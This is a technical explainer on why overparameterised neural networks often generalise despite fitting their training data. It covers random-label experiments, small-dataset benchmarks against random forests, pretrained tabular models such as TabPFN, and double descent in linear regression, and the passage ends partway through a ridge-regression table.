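# Whether large neural networks overfit small training sets, and what dimensionality has to do with it

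## What would it mean for a large network to overfit?

Overfitting happens when a model closely matches its training data but predicts new data badly. The classical way to avoid it is to keep the model small compared with the data. Many neural networks, the models behind modern image recognition and chatbots, are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit every training example exactly. Yet they often predict new data well. One family of explanations is that the count of adjustable numbers is the wrong measure of a model's size, and that a much smaller effective dimension governs how well it predicts new data. Whether that is right, and whether it still helps when there are few training examples, depends partly on what one means by overfitting.

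### How a network learns

A neural network is a formula that turns an input into a prediction. An image classifier, for example, maps a list of pixel values to a list of probabilities, one for each class. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The weights are the network's parameters, and even a small image classifier can have more than a million of them.

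Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For classifiers, the usual loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.1 gives 2.3, and one in ten thousand gives 9.2. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the average loss, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. In practice, the computer estimates this direction from a small batch of examples at a time, which makes the method "stochastic". It goes through the training data repeatedly, and each full pass is called an epoch.

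A low loss on the training set, the examples that the network learns from, doesn't show that the network will do well on new data. It can reach a low loss by memorisation, which means storing the details of each example instead of learning a pattern that the examples share. Researchers therefore hold back a test set, which they don't use in training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. Anyone comparing several models needs a third set, the validation set, to choose between them, because choosing the model that does best on the test set would make that model look better than it is.

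Two common precautions against overfitting are weight decay and early stopping. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, so a parameter stays large only if fitting the data keeps moving it away from zero. Early stopping means tracking the validation error during training and keeping the parameters from when it was lowest. Both are forms of regularisation, the general name for measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

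### What classical statistics expected

The standard illustration of overfitting uses polynomial curves. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* fit curves of different degrees to the same points. A quadratic is not flexible enough to follow the trend, a ninth-degree curve clearly overfits, and a fifth-degree curve does best on held-out points. Training error keeps falling as the degree rises, but error on new data forms a U when plotted against model size. Models on the left of the U are too simple to capture the pattern, and statisticians call their systematic error bias. Those on the right are so flexible that they change with the random details of the sample, a sensitivity called variance.

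Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this account to neural networks and came to a pessimistic conclusion about the networks of their day. The U-curve then settled into the textbooks. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, argued that the textbooks need correcting, after experiments in which making networks wider produced no such trade-off. (In some models the error rises with size and then falls again, a pattern that researchers call double descent.)

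In learning theory, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, made the classical intuition exact. It is the size of the largest set of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can separate three suitably placed points under any assignment of two labels, but cannot do so for any set of four. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, showed that the VC dimension of networks of simple on-off units grows roughly with the number of weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they suggested estimating the number of training examples needed by dividing the number of weights by the acceptable error rate. An accuracy of 90% would then take about ten examples per weight, which is much stricter than the common advice to have fewer parameters than examples.

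Baum and Haussler also proved a partial converse. For networks with one hidden layer, any learning method that uses far fewer examples will fail a fixed share of the time on some data that the network could have classified perfectly. The theorem concerns the worst possible data, so photographs or sentences may be much easier to learn.

Practice soon suggested that they are. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in a 1995 commentary on refereeing papers for the NeurIPS conference, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) discuss Breiman's question alongside a quip that Enrico Fermi attributed to John von Neumann, "With four parameters I can fit an elephant". They report that researchers still have not agreed on an answer.

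One early proposal was to use the size of a network's weights, rather than their number, to assess overfitting. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...*, proved an error bound that depends on A, a cap on the summed magnitudes of each unit's weights, and not on the number of units. This gave theoretical support to weight decay and early stopping, which both tend to keep weights small. However, the bound loosens quickly with depth. For a network of ℓ layers, it contains the product of A and a constant, raised to the power ℓ(ℓ+1)/2, which is 55 for ten layers.

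### The random-label experiment

A simple experiment turned Breiman's puzzle into a central problem of the field. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They then replaced every training label with one drawn at random from the ten classes and trained the same networks again. Training still succeeded, taking longer only by a small constant factor, even though the labels were now unrelated to the pictures and there was no pattern linking them to learn.

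These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues measured. "Random crops" is a form of data augmentation that shows the network a slightly different cut-out of each image every time.

| Network | Parameters | Labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | random crops, weight decay | 100.0 | 89.05 |
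| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | none | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | none | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | random crops, weight decay | 99.90 | 81.22 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | none | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | none | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three layers | 1,735,178 | true | weight decay | 100.0 | 53.35 |
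| Fully connected, three layers | 1,735,178 | true | none | 100.0 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, three layers | 1,735,178 | random | none | 100.0 | 10.48 |

By Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb, a network the size of the small Inception would need about 16 million training images to reach 90% accuracy. It came within a point of that with 50,000. Removing all regularisation lowered its accuracy by about three points, so regularisation helps, but it can hardly be the reason the network predicts well. The fully connected network has slightly more parameters than Inception and also classifies every training image correctly, but it gets barely half of the test images right. Neither the parameter count nor the training error can explain that difference in test accuracy.

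The result also held at larger scale, though less clearly. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. Regularisation mattered more at this scale. With true labels, test accuracy was 77.8% with full regularisation and 59.8% with none, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

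Capacity alone, then, cannot explain generalisation. The true-label and random-label runs use the same architecture and training procedure, so a bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on those must hold for both. The gap on random labels is about 90 percentage points, which makes any such bound nearly useless. Bounds based on VC dimension fail in this way, as do those based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels on average and takes its maximum value here. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, concedes that its title exaggerates and likewise concludes that the experiment rules out complexity measures that ignore the data, but not theories that take the data into account.

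Many researchers responded by looking for an "effective number of parameters" that would be small for networks that generalise. Several such measures seemed to track good generalisation, but a more extensive study found that the correlation was fairly weak, according to *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary that accompanied a later reprint of the experiment.

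The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a network *can* memorise 50,000 images, but not what it does when there is a pattern to find. They nonetheless wrote that successful networks may well make use of "massive memorization". Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found several differences between training on real data and training on noise. They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts. With real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, as one would expect if it were picking up patterns that some examples fit better than others. With pure noise as input, the differences between examples looked like chance. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, so it had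 learned the pattern first and the noise afterwards.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated this comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from a different random start. All 20 agreed on the training images, but on new images they grew steadily more confident and disagreed more, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Twenty networks trained on true labels largely agreed on new images as well. If they had only memorized 50,000 separate labels, there would be no reason to expect them to agree on images they had never seen. On large training sets, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy levelled off at around 10 for true labels, compared with around 35 for random labels.

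The random-label result has limits. AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels at all. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that this line of experiments did not use data augmentation, which nearly every practical image system uses.

### Four meanings of one word

The abstract *What is overfitting?* says that machine learning has coined many types of overfitting without making clear which basic concept they belong to, and finds most agreement on a large difference between training error and test error. By that standard, large networks often overfit. The unregularised Inception network has a gap of 14 points on CIFAR-10, and a larger version has a gap of 40 points on ImageNet. But the gap doesn't show whether a smaller network or a shorter training run would have done better, and people who worry about overfitting usually mean something more specific.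 The word has at least four such specific meanings, and a network can overfit in one sense without overfitting in the others.

The classical worry is that test error rises as the model grows or as training goes on, but one can happen without the other. Neal found that widening a network did not raise test error. Longer training did raise it slightly on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues' unregularised network peaked at 63.2% test accuracy and finished at 59.8%. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit from stopping early.

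A network can also become overconfident. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* attributes the late rise in test error to overconfidence. As the model fits its training examples more closely, it puts more probability on imperfect answers, so its mistakes add more to the loss. Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph and, with further training, lowers the probability of the correct class from one in ten to one in ten thousand. The loss on that photograph rises from 2.3 to 9.2, but accuracy doesn't change because the photograph was already misclassified. A plot of test loss may therefore show overfitting that a plot of test accuracy doesn't.

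Storing individual examples is a separate matter, and it need not ruin prediction. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, so they must have stored the false ones. Test error rose gradually with the share of false labels and reached the level of guessing only as that share approached 100%. Even when test error is low, storing a person's medical record from the training data harms that person.

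Finally, a network may rely on patterns peculiar to its dataset. Some of these are accidents of a small sample, and testing will reveal them because they are unlikely to recur in the test set. Others appear throughout the collection. If nearly every ship in a set of photographs sits on blue water, then blue water is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label without being part of the task. The test photographs normally come from the same collection, so they show the same blue water. A network that has learned to detect water will score well on both the training and test sets, with hardly any generalisation gap, but it will fail to recognise a ship in dry dock.

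## How well do large networks do when trained from scratch on few examples?

The networks in the random-label experiment had at least 50,000 training images, while doctors, ecologists and credit analysts often have a table with a few hundred rows. Experiments on small datasets support only part of the common advice that deep networks need far more data than that. Making a network larger rarely makes its predictions worse, even with a handful of examples per class. But a network trained from scratch, meaning from random parameters and on the small dataset alone, often predicts less accurately than a different kind of method.

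### Ninety thousand weights for a few hundred rows

In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) trained networks on 116 classification datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that spans agriculture, health, credit scoring and engineering. The median dataset had 601 training examples and the smallest had 10. Many were noisy, meaning that even the best possible rule would get some cases wrong.

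Olson and colleagues used one design throughout, with ten hidden layers of 100 units, and trained it for 200 epochs without tuning it to any dataset. The network has a little over 90,000 weights, and they counted 155 parameters per training example on average. Under Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb, it would need roughly 900,000 examples to reach 90% accuracy. The network usually fitted every training example within a couple of dozen epochs. They also trained a version with dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off a random share of the units (here 15%) at each training step so that the predictions can't depend too heavily on any one unit.

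The baseline was the random forest, which had ranked first among 179 classifiers in an earlier comparison on these data, though that comparison left out networks with many layers. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a deep enough tree fits its training data exactly but predicts erratically. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees, in this case 500. The data and questions that each tree uses are partly random.

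The forest was more accurate on 72 of the 116 datasets. Its average lead across all of them was 2.4 percentage points over the network without dropout and 1.5 points over the network with dropout. Both leads were statistically significant, but the difference of less than a point between the two networks was not. On individual datasets, either method could be much more accurate. On monks-2, for example, the network got 90.3% right and the forest got 62.9%, less than the 65.0% from always choosing the more common class.

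The network's performance did not collapse even without regularisation, which classical theory gives no reason to expect. The paper makes the stronger claim that the networks are "on par with" random forests, but this slightly overstates the result because the forest was reliably better.

### The network as an ensemble of sub-networks

Olson and colleagues argued that a large network resists overfitting for the same reason as a random forest. Every tree in a forest fits the noise in its training data, but different trees make different mistakes elsewhere, and many of these cancel in the vote. To look for something similar inside a trained network, they took apart its last step. For a problem with two classes, the network computes a score from the outputs h₁(x), …, h₁₀₀(x) of the last hidden layer:

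score(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w₁₀₀h₁₀₀(x)

The sign of the score decides the class. One can split each weight into, say, eight parts that add up to the original weight, and give one part to each of eight sub-networks. Their eight scores then add up to the original score.

Splitting a network into sub-networks proves nothing on its own, because giving each one an equal share of every weight would produce eight identical copies. Each sub-network therefore had to ignore a randomly chosen half of the hidden units and classify every training example correctly. Linear programming, an optimisation method, found such a split for a number of ten-layer networks, but in several experiments it found none for networks with few hidden layers.

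Olson and colleagues' illustration uses simulated points in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. Points within 0.3 of the centre always have the label 1. Points further out have the label 1 with probability 0.15 and −1 otherwise, so the best rule is to predict 1 inside the circle and −1 outside it. The training set was a grid of 400 points. A ten-layer network fitted all of them, including the stray 1s outside the circle, and still got 85% of 10,000 new points right, compared with 84% for a random forest. The stray points spoiled its predictions only in small patches around them. When Olson and colleagues split this network into eight sub-networks, each one also fitted all 400 points, but none got more than 82% of the new points right. The full network did better because the sub-networks made partly different mistakes, with an average correlation of 60%. A network needs only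 a handful of units to draw a circle, so they suggested that the later layers mainly averaged out noise.

In the public NIPS reviews of *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* (2018), one referee thought that both classifiers in this example had "over-fitted the training data quite badly". How badly the network overfit depends on how close its 15% error is to the lowest achievable. The paper gives the best rule an error of about 10%, but with a circle of radius 0.3, the stated probabilities imply about 14%. If so, the network's error is close to the best possible.

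The referee's other doubts are harder to answer. The analogy with a random forest is loose, because a forest gives its trees equal weight while training determines how much each sub-network contributes. Requiring perfect training accuracy makes little sense on some datasets. The paper also never tests whether networks predict better when their sub-networks disagree more, though its explanation depends on this.

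The results on real data are mixed too. The sub-networks' errors had low correlation on every dataset. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, the correlation was about 0.25, and the full network beat its best sub-network in every trial. On a set of Australian credit applications, however, the best of ten sub-networks was 6% more accurate than the full network, although picking the best of ten on the test data inflates its measured accuracy. The decomposition shows that the last layer of a deep network can be highly redundant, but it is still a conjecture that this redundancy is why the network predicts well.

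### Larger networks on fewer images

In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained many designs of image network on random subsets of four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to see how large networks do as the training set shrinks. In their most extreme case, they widened ResNet-101, a standard image network with more than 40 million parameters, to four times as many channels (the image-network counterpart of units per layer). This multiplied the parameter count by 16, to roughly 700 million. Even with only about 2,300 training photographs, or 2.3 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the wider network did no worse than the standard one.

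With so few images any network is close to guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose. The results on larger subsets are more informative. ResNet-101 needed about 384 channels in its first block to come close to its best performance, whether it had 10,000 training images or 1.2 million. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 needed between 1,024 and 2,048 units per layer at every size of training set. If small datasets called for small networks, the best width would have shrunk along with the data. (Nor did the error clearly peak at the interpolation threshold, the model size at which exact fitting first becomes possible.)

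They also found no pair of large designs whose ranking clearly reversed as the training set grew. They hypothesize that the design that does better on a small subset will also do better on a larger one, as long as both networks are large enough to fit the full dataset. If so, researchers could compare designs with less computation by training on a fraction of their data.

### Why the loss can rise while the error rate stays flat

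By one measure, the networks in these experiments overfitted severely. On small training sets, the average loss on held-out images, also called the cross-entropy, climbed as training went on. The share of misclassified images barely moved. The cause is the overconfidence that the previous section described, and it comes from the way a network produces probabilities. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores as follows:

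probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up all the scores, which pushes the probability of each correct answer towards 1. When the network misclassifies a new image, the larger scores also raise the probability it assigns to the wrong answer. But multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest, so the error rate stays the same.

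Temperature scaling reverses this by dividing every score by a single number T, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Bornschein and colleagues held back a tenth of the available images and chose the T that gave the lowest loss on them, without changing the network's other parameters.

Suppose a network has to classify ten photographs, nine of aeroplanes and one of a ship, as aeroplane, ship or lorry. If it gives every photograph a score of 9 for aeroplane, 1 for ship and 0 for lorry, it is right nine times out of ten.

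| | Before scaling (T = 1) | After scaling (T = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "aeroplane" | 99.95% | 89.3% |
| Probability of "ship" | 0.03% | 6.2% |
| Loss on the ship | 8.00 | 2.78 |
| Loss on each aeroplane | 0.0005 | 0.11 |
| Average loss over the ten photographs | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The network still misclassifies the ship as an aeroplane. But it now gives its answers a probability of 89%, which is about how often they are correct, and the average loss has halved.

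With this correction, the held-out loss in the experiments became as stable as the error rate, even without early stopping. Most of the apparent overfitting was therefore overconfidence. Some was real, because performance often slipped slightly around the point where the training error levelled off, though larger networks and better-tuned training usually reduced the effect. Overconfidence matters when someone needs the probabilities themselves, such as a doctor weighing a 3% risk against a 30% risk, but not when they only need the most likely class.

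### Comparisons with older methods

A larger network may do no worse than a smaller one and still do badly. Linse and Martinetz (2022), in *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, trained three networks to tell apart similar kinds of birds, aircraft, flowers and cars, with no regularisation or data augmentation. All three fitted every training image. The table gives their test accuracy in per cent. The last column gives older results for support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between classes, using hand-designed image features.

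| Images | Classes | Training images per class | ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) | ResNet-101 (43 million) | VGG19 (140 million) | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 30 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 67 | 49.9 | 58.9 | 68.8 | 48.7 |
| Flowers | 102 | 10 | 37.2 | 40.5 | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| Cars | 196 | about 42 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 16.1 | 69.5 |

Random guessing would get 1% or less, so every network learned something general from a few dozen images per class. On an easier task, telling aeroplanes from motorbikes, VGG19 reached about 95% with only 20 images of each. The paper concludes that the two larger networks consistently beat the smallest, but its figures don't quite support this, since VGG19 was the least accurate on flowers and cars. VGG19 also differs from the ResNets in design, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of size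 alone. Between the two ResNets, the larger one was more accurate in all four rows.

On cars, however, the support vector machine was nearly three times as accurate as the best network. This is probably because 42 photographs per class are too few for a network to learn good visual features, whereas the support vector machine used ready-made features. A smaller network would not have closed the gap, since ResNet-18 did worse than ResNet-101.

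One can also take width to its limit. In an infinitely wide network, training on squared error with tiny steps gives the same predictions as kernel regression, a much older method that predicts a new label from the training labels and gives more weight to similar examples. The measure of similarity between two inputs x and x′ is the neural tangent kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = the sum, over all parameters θ, of (∂f(x)/∂θ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

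Here f is the network's output. The kernel is large for two inputs when parameter changes that raise the output for one also raise it for the other. This calculation is practical on small datasets because it doesn't require handling the infinitely many parameters individually.

In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) tested the kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide network on 90 UCI datasets. A support vector machine with this kernel averaged 81.95% accuracy, compared with 81.56% for random forests and about 81% for ordinary networks. The kernel and the forests were nearly tied, with the forests doing better on 40 datasets and worse on 42. The kernel is exactly equivalent to an infinitely wide network only in kernel regression, not in the support vector machine used here. With 320 training images from CIFAR-10,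 kernel regression classified 36.6% of test images correctly and a finite ResNet 33.2%. The ResNet caught up at 1,280 images, and on the whole of CIFAR-10 infinite networks have an error 6 to 8 points higher than finite ones. Arora and colleagues suspect that random starting parameters make a finite network's predictions more variable, which lowers accuracy most when data are scarce. Infinite width did not cause the overfitting that a parameter count would suggest.

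Other results were less favorable to networks. Klambauer, Unterthiner and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Normalizing Neural Networks*, compared methods on 121 UCI datasets, of which 75 had fewer than 1,000 examples. On those 75, random forests and support vector machines outperformed every type of fully connected network in the study. On the 46 larger datasets, the paper's new type of network ranked first. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, later ranked first on the 75 small datasets with a network that compares each input with patterns in a memory, but its lead over support vector machines, random forests and the 2017 network was not statistically significant.

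These results don't contradict the finding that extra size does little harm. Klambauer and colleagues chose the depth and width of each network on validation data, so they could have picked a smaller network wherever it would have helped, and the networks still lost. Choosing a network's size is a separate decision from choosing whether to use a network at all. By 2020 the evidence favoured a large network over a small one, if one had the computing power to train it. But for a table with a few hundred rows, a random forest was usually as accurate or slightly more accurate, and was less work.

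### Networks pretrained on artificial tables

Networks have since become much more competitive on small tables. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a regularly updated comparison of methods on 51 datasets with between 500 and 250,000 training examples. The networks' main competitors were gradient-boosted trees, which add trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. With conventional tuning, the boosted-tree program CatBoost came first. But when the researchers combined the predictions of many differently tuned versions of each method, networks trained from scratch matched or beat boosted trees. If a single network already averaged out its own mistakes as thoroughly as Olson and colleagues proposed, averaging many networks should produce a smaller gain.

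On the smaller datasets, with up to 10,000 examples, a pretrained network called TabPFN v2 performed best by a wide margin. It is a tabular foundation model, which developers train once and users then apply to their own tables. *When Does Small Data Work?* (2026), a study of crowd monitoring at the Hajj pilgrimage, explains that a program generates millions of artificial tables from made-up systems of cause and effect, each imitating the way columns relate to an outcome in real data. From these tables, the network learns to predict missing outcomes from a set of completed rows. The user supplies the labelled rows and the new ones together, and the network predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without changing its parameters. This is in-context learning, which also allows a chatbot to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

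The classical worry about having more parameters than examples hardly applies to a model used in this way. The latest version has 220 million parameters, and a user may have only 200 rows, but those rows don't change the parameters. They only help select among patterns that the network learned from the artificial tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes the original model as having learned "a Bayesian-like inference algorithm", meaning roughly that it uses the rows supplied to update its initial assumptions about how tables behave. More rows still help, and *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes that the performance of such models depends heavily on the number of rows.

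The first TabPFN could take only 1,000 rows. TabPFN-2.5 raised the limit to 50,000 and performed as well as complex ensembles tuned for four hours, according to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026). Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from the company that develops these models, describes a version released in September 2026 that handles a million rows. Its strongest variant ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena. The best method there without pretraining is RealMLP, also a neural network, and the new model beats it in 96% of comparisons. The most accurate choice for a small table in 2026 is therefore usually a large neural network, provided that it is pretrained.

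This holds best when the new rows resemble the training rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested three earlier pretrained models against eight other methods on 142 datasets, some with as few as 100 rows. The pretrained models led on datasets of up to 10,000 rows and wherever a random split into training and test rows was appropriate. On very large tables, they lost to boosted trees and to networks trained from scratch. They also lost to these methods on grouped data, where the test rows come from, for example, a hospital with no rows in the training set. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 narrows these gaps and matches the other methods on grouped data in tables of up to 100,000 rows. Over the full range of sizes, tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still do best on grouped data and on predicting later cases from earlier ones.

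## Can a model fit noisy data exactly and still predict well?

Large networks can fit every label in a small dataset, including wrong ones, and often still predict well. We have no formula that predicts when a deep network will do this, but we do have one for linear regression. Linear regression is far simpler, but its test error rises and falls with model size in much the same way.

### Linear regression with more features than examples

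Suppose that each example consists of p numbers, its features, and an outcome y:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

The coefficients β are the signal that a model should learn, and ε is random noise with variance σ². The features are independent standard normal variables, so they are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. Given n training examples, least-squares regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared error on those examples.

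With fewer features (p) than examples (n), there is a single best fit, and it leaves some training error. Once p reaches n, regression can match every outcome exactly, including the noise, so p = n is called the interpolation threshold. Beyond it, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This choice is not entirely arbitrary, because gradient descent reaches the same solution if all the coefficients start at zero.

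No method can predict the noise in a new example, so the useful quantity is the excess error, the average squared error on new examples minus σ². With isotropic features, it equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Part of it comes from noise in the training outcomes, which pushes the fitted coefficients away from the true ones. Let X be the table of training features, with n rows and p columns. Below the threshold, the noise shifts the coefficients by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, and above it by Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. The average squared length of this shift is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹ in the one case and of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ in the other. There are p such entries below the threshold, each with an average of 1/(n−p−1), and n above it, each with an average of 1/(p−n−1). This gives

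error from noise = σ²p/(n−p−1) if p is at most n−2

error from noise = σ²n/(p−n−1) if p is at least n+2

Swapping n and p turns one formula into the other. For values of p in between, a few unlucky training sets produce errors so large that the average is infinite. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved these formulas for any finite number of examples and features.

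Above the threshold, the model also misses some of the signal. The minimum-norm solution is always a weighted sum of the n training examples, so it lies in an n-dimensional slice of a p-dimensional space. On average, a random slice of that size captures a share n/p of the squared length of β, and the model misses the rest:

missed signal = (β₁² + … + βₚ²)(1 − n/p)

The table shows the results for 100 examples, noise of variance 1 and coefficients whose squares add up to 5.

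| Features p | Error from noise | Missed signal | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.45 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.50 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 |

With 1,000 features, the model fits all the noise in its training set, yet the noise barely harms its predictions. But the model has also learned very little. Its excess error is 4.61, only slightly better than the 5 it would get by predicting zero every time.

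### Why the error peaks at the threshold

The simplest case has one example and one feature. The outcome is y = xβ + ε, so an exact fit sets the coefficient to y/x, which is β + ε/x. If x is 0.01, the fit multiplies the noise by 100. A second example would help, because regression gives more weight to the example with the larger x. A second feature would also help, because the minimum-norm solution could then divide the noise between two coefficients, and the error would be large only if both features were close to zero.

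In higher dimensions, a model that fits noisy data exactly can predict badly because of directions in which the training examples hardly vary. For n examples with p features, the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n measure how much the examples vary in each of p perpendicular directions. For large datasets, the smallest positive eigenvalue is about (1 − √(p/n))². With 100 examples, this is 0.09 for 50 features, 0.003 for 90, 0.002 for 110 and 4.7 for 1,000. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) attributes the peak in the test error to this dip.

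Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out how the error develops during gradient descent. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, after training for a time t (in suitable units), the contribution of the noise is

(σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²

while the part of the coefficient that the model has yet to learn shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). Take σ² = 1 and compare a strong direction, with λ = 1, to a weak one, with λ = 0.01. By t = 5, the model has learned more than 99% of the coefficient in the strong direction, and noise in the weak direction has added only 0.24 to the error. If training continues indefinitely, the weak direction eventually adds 100. Early stopping therefore works well near the threshold, where weak directions are common.

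Above the threshold, at least p − n of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. Gradient descent never moves the parameters in the corresponding directions, which Advani and Saxe call a frozen subspace, so the extra parameters can't fit noise. But the parameters keep their starting values in these directions, which is why large models need small initial weights.

Networks with non-linear units have no such exact solution, so Advani and Saxe simulated them, training one network on noisy examples generated by another. Training for too long did the most damage when the network's size matched the number of examples, and less when the network was smaller or larger. When training was stopped early, at the best moment, the error kept falling as the network grew, even when it had more hidden units than examples and was much larger than the network that had generated them. Simulations with MNIST, a collection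 of handwritten digits, showed the same pattern.

### Double descent in neural networks

In another 2019 paper, Belkin, Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal named this pattern "double descent": test error rises towards the interpolation threshold and falls beyond it. They found it in neural networks and random forests as well as in linear models. Physicists and statisticians had described the peak in simple models since 1989, but few people had connected it with the success of large networks.

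Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the finding to modern deep networks in *Deep Double Descent*, also published in 2019. They trained ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-10, often after randomising some of the labels. The peak was clearest when many labels were false, as the linear formula would suggest, since the error from noise is proportional to σ². This may also be why Bornschein and colleagues, who used the original labels, saw no clear peak. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the peak's location depends on more than the number of parameters. It comes where a given network and training procedure can only just fit the training set, so training for longer can move it.

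More data can therefore make predictions worse. In the linear model with 110 features, the excess error is 3.6 with 50 examples, 11.6 with 100, and 1.2 with 200. Going from 50 to 100 examples helps the model learn more of the signal, but it also brings the model close to the threshold, where noise does the most harm. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that translate German into English. At some network sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000.

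The largest model can sometimes be the best one, though not in the table above, where the best model has 50 features because every added feature spreads the same signal more thinly. Belkin and colleagues give a case in which the outcome depends on 100 individually weak features and there are 40 examples. The squared coefficients add up to 1 and the noise has variance 0.04. The model uses a random selection of the features, and those it leaves out act as additional noise. By their formula, the expected squared error, including the unavoidable 0.04, is 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20 and infinite around 40. It then drops to 0.89 with 80 features and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model beats every model with fewer than 40 features.

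The result depends on not knowing which features matter. If the squared coefficient of the j-th feature is instead proportional to 1/j², and the modeller adds the most important features first, the same formula gives a minimum error of about 0.12, with only 14 features. Using all 100 still gives 0.67. Belkin and colleagues associate random selection with machine learning, where features are plentiful and weak, and contrast it with scientific work, where people choose features carefully. Someone with 40 patients and good medical knowledge may be closer to the scientific case.

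### Regularisation removes the peak

The peak appears when only the choice of the minimum-norm solution restrains the coefficients. Ridge regression, the linear counterpart of weight decay, adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training error, where λ is a constant chosen by the user. In effect, the penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue of XᵀX, so the noise is never divided by a number close to zero. As λ approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution.

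For isotropic features, the best λ is p times σ² divided by the sum of the squared coefficients. In the example with 100 training examples, that is 10 for 50 features and 200 for 1,000. The standard large-sample formula then gives these excess errors:

| Features p | Minimum-norm or ordinary least squares | Ridge with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
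| 200 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

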